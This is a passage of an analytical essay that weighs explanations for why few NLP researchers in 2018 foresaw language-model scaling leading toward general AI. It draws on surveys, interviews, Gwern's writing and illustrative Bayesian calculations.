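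Amodei's document is a reminder that people believed things in 2018 that they did not publish. How much can anyone infer from the shortage of public statements? Suppose that *N* researchers are working in a field, that a share *b* of them privately accept the general-AI claim, and that each believer has a probability *q* of saying so in a lasting public document. If they decide independently, the chance of finding no statement at all is

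P(silence) = (1 − *q*)^(*bN*)

Ruder's newsletter reported that more than 2,500 people attended the last big language-processing conference of 2018. This estimate uses 2,500 people and invented percentages. If 2% of them believed that pretraining might lead to general AI, and each believer had a 2% chance of saying so, there would be 50 believers and a 36% chance that none of them said it. If 20% believed it, there would be 500 believers, and the chance that none of them said it would fall to about one in 24,000. A lack of such statements is therefore good evidence that the belief was not widespread, but very weak evidence against a small minority of believers.

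The result depends heavily on *q*. If each believer had only a 0.2% chance of speaking up, there would be a 37% chance that 500 believers all stayed silent. Their decisions would also not be independent, since whatever discouraged one researcher from writing about general AI would probably have discouraged the others.

Sutskever and Brockman's silence is easier to interpret. They were already telling audiences that general AI might be near, so embarrassment about the subject can't explain why they said so little about language models when they explained why. They may have kept some results private for other reasons, but the most likely explanation is that in 2018 they thought games, robots and the growth of computing were better evidence.

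## Why few researchers saw a trajectory

In 2018, Sutskever and Brockman were at least asking whether general AI might be near. Most language researchers did not raise the question in print, even after GPT-1 and BERT. There are seven main explanations. Several could be true together, but they imply different things about who missed the trend and what would have changed their minds.

### The surveys and interviews

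Most of the evidence comes from years later. In 2025, Quanta Magazine published an oral history based on interviews with 19 current and former NLP researchers. Knowing how things turned out can distort memory in either direction. Someone who was mildly doubtful in 2018 may remember being astonished, because that makes a better story, while someone mildly hopeful may remember having been sure. The meaning of "language model" has also shifted, as Zhu and Rzeszotarski showed, so someone who recalls believing in language models may not be thinking of the ones that existed in 2018.

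Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues (2023), in *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past*, interviewed 26 NLP researchers for about an hour each between November 2022 and May 2023. ChatGPT, released in the first month, came up often. Most participants worked in North America. Each had at least three publications, so the study leaves out people who left the field early.

*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) surveyed the field in May and June 2022, two years after GPT-3 but before ChatGPT. The 327 respondents had each recently co-authored at least two papers at the field's main venues, and they made up about 5% of those eligible. They said whether they agreed with each statement in the survey, then guessed what share of their colleagues would agree. The sample overrepresented Americans and Twitter users.

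Only one of the four studies predates the 2018 systems. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a survey from May and June 2016, to which 352 machine-learning researchers responded, 21% of those contacted. Hindsight can't have affected the answers, but they also can't show how anyone reacted to BERT.

### What fine-tuned scores left out

A score measured after fine-tuning doesn't show what a network can do on tasks it wasn't trained for. If relying on such scores kept researchers from seeing general ability, they should have changed their minds once they tested a model without fine-tuning.

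Some researchers did see a trajectory. Christopher Potts, a linguist at Stanford, told Quanta that when his group got early access to GPT-3, he planned to show his colleagues that it was a "party trick" by having it fail at logic questions. After several attempts, he had to tell them it was much more than that. Christopher Callison-Burch of the University of Pennsylvania tried GPT-3 on the dissertation topics of his recent doctoral students and thought he could reproduce five years of a student's work in about a month.

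Before that, fine-tuning had made success look routine. One researcher told Gururaja and colleagues that if they fine-tuned BERT for a new task, "it's probably going to get some high accuracy", and the work would end there. The researcher had previously worked in computer vision and remembered a similar run of papers there, each fine-tuning a network trained on ImageNet on another dataset.

But GPT-3 was about 1,500 times the size of GPT-1, so these reactions may show only that the models had more general ability by 2020. GPT-1's tests without fine-tuning were public in June 2018, and a program that counted matching words beat it on one of them. Yejin Choi, who studies common sense in AI, recalled that the commonsense knowledge she got from GPT-2 was "near zero", while about two-thirds of what she got from GPT-3 was good. The 2018 models therefore probably had little general ability that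 the benchmarks failed to show.

Perplexity could hide an ability for a different reason. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern gives the example "Janelle ate some ice cream, because she likes sweet things like ice cream". A model that can't connect names with pronouns has to guess between "he" and "she". An even guess costs it −log₂ 0.5, or one bit, and a model that knows the answer pays nothing. The sentence has 73 characters, so the difference is

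1 / 73 ≈ 0.014 bits per character

A fairly good model's total error is between one and two bits per character, so learning which names go with which pronouns would lower its error on this sentence by about 1%, and by less on text with fewer pronouns. Researchers who tracked only the average error could miss this skill, even though any reader would notice it.

### Distrust after the artifact studies

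If the artifact studies taught researchers to distrust gains, the researchers who knew those studies best should have been the slowest to see a trend. Potts's first reaction to GPT-3 fits this, because he expected to find that it had memorized the outputs that impressed people.

The damaging results for BERT did not appear until 2019, so in 2018 only the findings about older systems could have made people cautious. Some of the scepticism predates 2018. Thomas McCoy, who later led the HANS study, remembers his research team discussing in the summer of 2017 whether to look into transformers. Everyone concluded that they were "clearly just a flash in the pan".

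Samuel Bowman is a counterexample. He knew about shortcuts, having helped expose the artifacts in SNLI, yet he also came to think that scale would produce powerful general systems.

By 2022 distrust of benchmarks was very common. In the survey by Michael and colleagues, 88% of respondents said the field focused too much on benchmark scores, and only 36% thought that tests using text alone could in principle measure how well a model understands language. Yet 57% agreed that recent large-scale models were significant steps toward general AI, so at least about 45% must have both thought this and objected to the focus on benchmarks. Distrust of benchmarks did not prevent people from seeing progress toward general AI in 2022, though by then they had seen GPT-3.

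### A field that wanted to explain language

Many people entered the field because they wanted to know how language works, and a larger network does not explain that. If this is why they overlooked the trajectory, we would expect them to have lost interest in bigger models while accepting that those models scored higher.

Julian Michael, who led the 2022 survey, was a doctoral student when BERT appeared. He told Quanta that the work became a "scaling game" in which larger models could beat any benchmark, and that he did not find this "inherently interesting". Ellie Pavlick of Brown University remembers a Google workshop at which Jakob Uszkoreit, one of the transformer's inventors, stressed how little its design drew on knowledge of language. The academics there mostly concluded that it was "all just hacks".

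The low status of scaling work also made researchers less likely to see a trajectory. Gururaja and colleagues found that interviewees divided research into an "exploit" phase, applying a new method to everything, and an "explore" phase, looking for its flaws or for something new. Most gave exploit work low status. One mid-career researcher left "pushing numbers" to graduate students. Several considered scaling exploit work because it was easy and almost sure to succeed. A minority disagreed, saying that training a large model takes difficult engineering and that recent models had shown abilities nobody expected. Many participants said that other people valued scale, but few valued it highly themselves as a contribution to research.

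Lack of interest is a better explanation for why few academics studied scaling than for why few expected it to work, since researchers can extrapolate a trend they find dull. The field also cared a great deal about performance, whatever people thought of the methods. In 2021, 46.7% of the papers in its main archive cited BERT.

Many researchers also seem to have predicted how well the models would perform from whether they thought the theory was right. Raymond Mooney, who directs an AI laboratory at the University of Texas at Austin, still thinks the transformer is conceptually the wrong model of language processing, but he told Quanta that he hadn't realized such a model could do amazing things with enough data. He may be right about the theory, but a model can perform well without processing language as humans do.

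The same mixture appears in the 2022 survey. Half the respondents thought that explicit representations of linguistic structure would be necessary to solve some important practical problems, and 51% said the same of strong built-in assumptions designed by experts. These respondents were predicting that scaling alone would fall short, so their doubts reflected more than a lack of interest.

### The expected plateau

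Bowman told Quanta that the "background assumption" after BERT was that transformers would not get much better without new breakthroughs. People who believed this would have admired BERT, expected small gains, and been surprised when larger models kept improving.

Some evidence from 2018 supports this. The four-layer ELMo had barely improved on the two-layer one, and Dan Klein told WIRED that he was unsure how much more data would help. Michael, who found scaling dull, also remembers that progress on benchmarks after BERT went "way faster than expected".

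Bowman had an unusual vantage point because he often checked the results that teams submitted to a benchmark leaderboard. He noticed that more and more of them came from applying old or simple ideas at a larger scale. He says it became clear to him that scale mainly determined how far the systems would go. He probably reached this conclusion after November 2018, when he told the New York Times that BERT was a step toward "still-faraway goals".

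The expectation of a plateau can't explain much about why few researchers saw a trajectory after 2019. In July of that year, RoBERTa beat BERT with almost the same design, and by October T5 was within a point of the human score on SuperGLUE. Anyone who still expected progress to level off soon needed a new reason to think so.

In 2022, Michael and colleagues asked survey respondents whether scaling up existing techniques, using any amount of computing power and data that could exist this century, would be enough to solve practically any important problem in NLP. Only 17% agreed with this very strong claim. On average, respondents had guessed that 47% would, which was the survey's largest gap between actual and predicted agreement.

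More people saw a trajectory than the 17% suggests. Since 57% thought recent models were significant steps toward general AI, many evidently believed that scaling was taking the field somewhere important but would not be enough. By 2022, belief in scaling seemed far more common than it was, perhaps because its supporters were prominent. This was probably not yet the case in 2018, because the best-known supporters became prominent only with GPT-2 and GPT-3, so private believers may have had more reason to feel alone. Even in 2022, holding the view could hurt a researcher's standing. Liam Dugan, then a new doctoral student, remembers dismissing the people who expected scaling to produce general intelligence as a "completely crazy side" of the field.

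### Separate communities and the cost of computing

According to Bowman, the people in industry who did much of the early work on scaling had never been closely involved with academic NLP. Academics saw them as outsiders, the two groups seldom talked, and their views of what was happening grew apart. If Bowman is right, industry researchers should have seen the trend earlier than academics did.

The 2022 survey found a roughly similar division. Among academics, 82% said private firms had too much influence on the field, compared with 58% of respondents in industry. People who objected to industry's influence also tended to think the field focused too much on scale, with a correlation of 0.43. The survey can't show whether the distance between the groups caused their disagreement or resulted from it.

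Bowman was in touch with both sides by 2021. In the acknowledgements of *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, he thanks Jared Kaplan, lead author of OpenAI's paper on scaling laws, for comments on a draft. He also thanks contributors to the AI Alignment Forum, a website for research on the risks of advanced AI.

Baidu's power laws, GPT-1's tests without fine-tuning and BERT's comparison of model sizes were all public by the end of 2018, so academics could learn the facts without private conversations. But they lacked the company of people who took those results as a reason to build much larger models.

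The cost of computing is a related explanation. Some researchers told Gururaja and colleagues they feared that the field was creating an "upper class of AI", with everyone else building on models they could not reproduce. Costs were lower in 2018, but most universities still could not afford experiments much bigger than GPT-1 or BERT, while a large technology company could. Cost therefore explains who could test the trend, but not why so few people extrapolated from the published tables.

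Google had the money, had invented the transformer and built BERT, yet OpenAI trained GPT-3 first. Gwern argued in 2020 that OpenAI's rivals lacked "the courage of their convictions". In his account, Google's main AI group cared about products it could use soon, while DeepMind believed it had to find the right algorithms for general AI one module at a time, as if rebuilding a mammal's brain, so it had no reason to bet heavily on one simple method. As evidence, he pointed out in October 2020, five months after the GPT-3 paper, that nobody had trained a comparable model, although doing so would have cost little compared with other projects these companies funded.

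Gwern was judging from outside, and his own description of DeepMind undercuts the charge that it lacked conviction. A laboratory that spends a decade looking for the right algorithms has convictions, though different ones from OpenAI's. He also notes that OpenAI could never have beaten DeepMind by copying its approach, so it had little to lose by betting on scale. Ordinary incentives, rather than a lack of courage, might explain the difference. Five months was also a short time to respond. DeepMind announced a 280-billion-parameter model in December 2021, and Google announced one with 540 billion the following April.

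### Attention on reinforcement learning

People who took general AI seriously in 2018 may have been watching games and robots instead of text. Sutskever's and Brockman's talks that year fit this well. Gwern later became one of the best-known advocates of scaling, but the summary line of Gwern's newsletter for the month GPT-1 appeared, *June 2018 News* (2018), lists genetics, reinforcement learning, cats and experimentation, and not language models. A summary line is only slight evidence of what a writer thought important.

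Machine-learning researchers in general were not ignoring language. Grace and colleagues asked in 2016 when AI would reach 32 milestones. These are some of the median answers:

| Milestone | Years from 2016 to a 50% chance |
|---|---|
| Beat the best players of StarCraft II at least half the time | 6 |
| Answer simple factual questions using the internet, better than an expert | 7.2 |
| Translate about as well as a fluent amateur | 8 |
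| Write Python code for simple algorithms | 8.2 |
| Outperform professional testers on all Atari games | 8.8 |
| Write a high-school history essay that gets a high grade | 9.6 |
| Write a New York Times bestseller | 33 |
| Prove publishable theorems on its own | 43.4 |

They expected several language milestones at about the same time as the games. But their combined forecast gave machines a 50% chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people only after 45 years. When a differently worded question asked about automating every occupation, the forecast reached 50% only after 122 years. So they thought a machine might write a good essay in 2026 while general AI was still decades away.

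Researchers with these expectations would have seen BERT's success as good news about language but little evidence about general AI. They had already predicted that AI would master specific tasks one by one. Grace and colleagues asked about each milestone separately, so the answers don't show whether respondents imagined one system reaching many of them.

Researchers did respond to progress in language, at least in their forecasts of language milestones. *Forecasting AI Progress* reports a 2019 survey in which researchers gave an even chance of an AI-written bestseller by 2034. It lists the 2016 forecast as 2059, but the figure in Grace and colleagues' paper implies 2049, so the new date was either 25 or 15 years earlier. *Forecasting AI Progress* suggests that transformers such as BERT may explain the change.

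*Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"* later found that text generation and coding had progressed faster than the experts predicted, while game playing and robotics had progressed more slowly. One would expect this error from people who were too impressed by reinforcement learning. It also found that the experts had been fairly good at judging which areas would move fastest, so the error was not extreme.

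This explanation fits only the few people, such as Sutskever and Brockman, who were already thinking about general AI. Most NLP researchers had no rival route to general AI to distract them.

### How much the 2018 results justified

The 2018 results may have been too weak to support a conclusion about general AI, in which case researchers made no mistake. The trajectory may look obvious now only because people know what came later.

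An invented example shows how much the results should have changed a careful reader's mind. Let *S* be the claim that scaling up pretrained language models would supply a large part of general AI. By Bayes' rule, a reader who sees a result *E* should update like this:

odds of *S* after *E* = odds of *S* before × P(*E* if *S* is true) / P(*E* if *S* is false)

Suppose the reader starts with a 5% probability, which is odds of 5 to 95, or 0.053. The larger BERT then beats the smaller one, even on small datasets. The reader gives this result a probability of 0.9 if *S* is true and 0.5 if *S* is false, because bigger models often help a little anyway. Multiplying the odds by 0.9/0.5, or 1.8, raises them to 0.095, a probability of about 9%.

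The reader next considers GPT-1's improvement on tasks without fine-tuning, and assigns this result a probability of 0.8 if *S* is true and 0.3 if *S* is false. This multiplies the odds of *S* by 2.67, to 0.253, or a probability of about 20%.

Multiplying the two factors assumes that the results are independent given whether *S* is true. They probably are not, since better word prediction could have produced both. If, after seeing BERT's gains from size, the reader gives GPT-1's improvement a 0.85 chance if *S* is true and 0.45 if false, the final probability of *S* is about 15%.

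The example also leaves out contrary evidence, such as the small gain from doubling ELMo's layers. If that result had a 40% chance of occurring when *S* is true and a 60% chance when *S* is false, including it would lower the original 20% to about 14%.

The starting point and the strength of the evidence matter more than these corrections. In the table, the sceptical reader gives BERT's gains a 0.8 chance and GPT-1's a 0.6 chance even if *S* is false, while the generous reader gives them 0.3 and 0.1. Both readers keep the same chances for the case where *S* is true, and both treat the results as independent.

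| Starting probability of *S* | Sceptical reading (odds × 1.5) | Reading above (odds × 4.8) | Generous reading (odds × 24) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.5% | 5% | 20% |
| 5% | 7% | 20% | 56% |
| 20% | 27% | 55% | 86% |

The generous reading is hard to defend, because GPT-1's scores without fine-tuning were uneven and covered only four tasks. To end above 50%, a person had to start above about 17% on that reading, which multiplies the odds by 4.8, and above 40% on the sceptical one. A low starting point was also reasonable, because researchers surveyed in 2016 gave only a 10% chance that machines would outperform people at every task within nine years, by any method.

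Gwern's account of his own doubts supports this. He knew the argument that a perfect predictor of text would need to understand whatever the text is about, but it had never convinced him. He thought that learning to reason might take more text than exists, or that a network might spend all its capacity on facts and style, or need a different design to handle abstraction. He compared the argument to theoretical algorithms that would achieve general intelligence given an impossibly large computer. Nothing published in 2018 ruled out these possibilities. In 2020 he wrote that he knew of nobody who had predicted, with numbers, that GPT-3's abilities would appear at the model size they did.

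In hindsight, it is also easy to overlook the trends that led elsewhere. Someone who extrapolated from every impressive trend in 2018 would have been at least as confident in Sutskever's idea of a society of competing agents, because the Dota program had improved faster than anything in language.

This defence is much stronger for the claim about general AI than for the claim about scaling. Baidu's curves and BERT's comparison of sizes were good evidence that larger models would keep improving on language tasks, and anyone who expected a plateau in late 2018 was going against most of the evidence. Even for general AI, a rise from 5% to 20% would have been a reason to discuss the possibility and run a larger experiment. OpenAI did so with GPT-2, while most of the field did neither.

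### Which explanations can be told apart

Insufficient evidence and hidden ability are the easiest pair of explanations to tell apart, because researchers don't have to rely on memory and can still give GPT-1 and GPT-2 the kinds of test that revealed GPT-3's abilities. If the older models fail, there was little ability for the 2018 benchmarks to miss. Choi's experience with GPT-2 suggests that the older models would mostly fail.

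The effects of cost and conviction can also be separated by looking at organizations that could afford to scale. Google could in 2018, and its example shows that money alone was not enough to make an organization do so. The example does not show whether Google lacked courage or had reasonably judged, on the evidence, that other projects were better bets.

A researcher who was only bored would have been indifferent when T5 approached human scores, while one who expected a plateau would have been startled. Michael recalls both reactions, so the two explanations can apply to the same person.

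Distrust of benchmarks and the expectation of a plateau are much harder to separate, because both lead a researcher to expect little from a model larger than BERT, and people rarely wrote down their reasons at the time. McCoy's story shows that some low expectations came before the artifact studies, but it is one person's memory of one team. A survey in late 2018 that asked NLP researchers what they expected from a model a hundred times the size of BERT, and why, could have settled more than the later interviews can.
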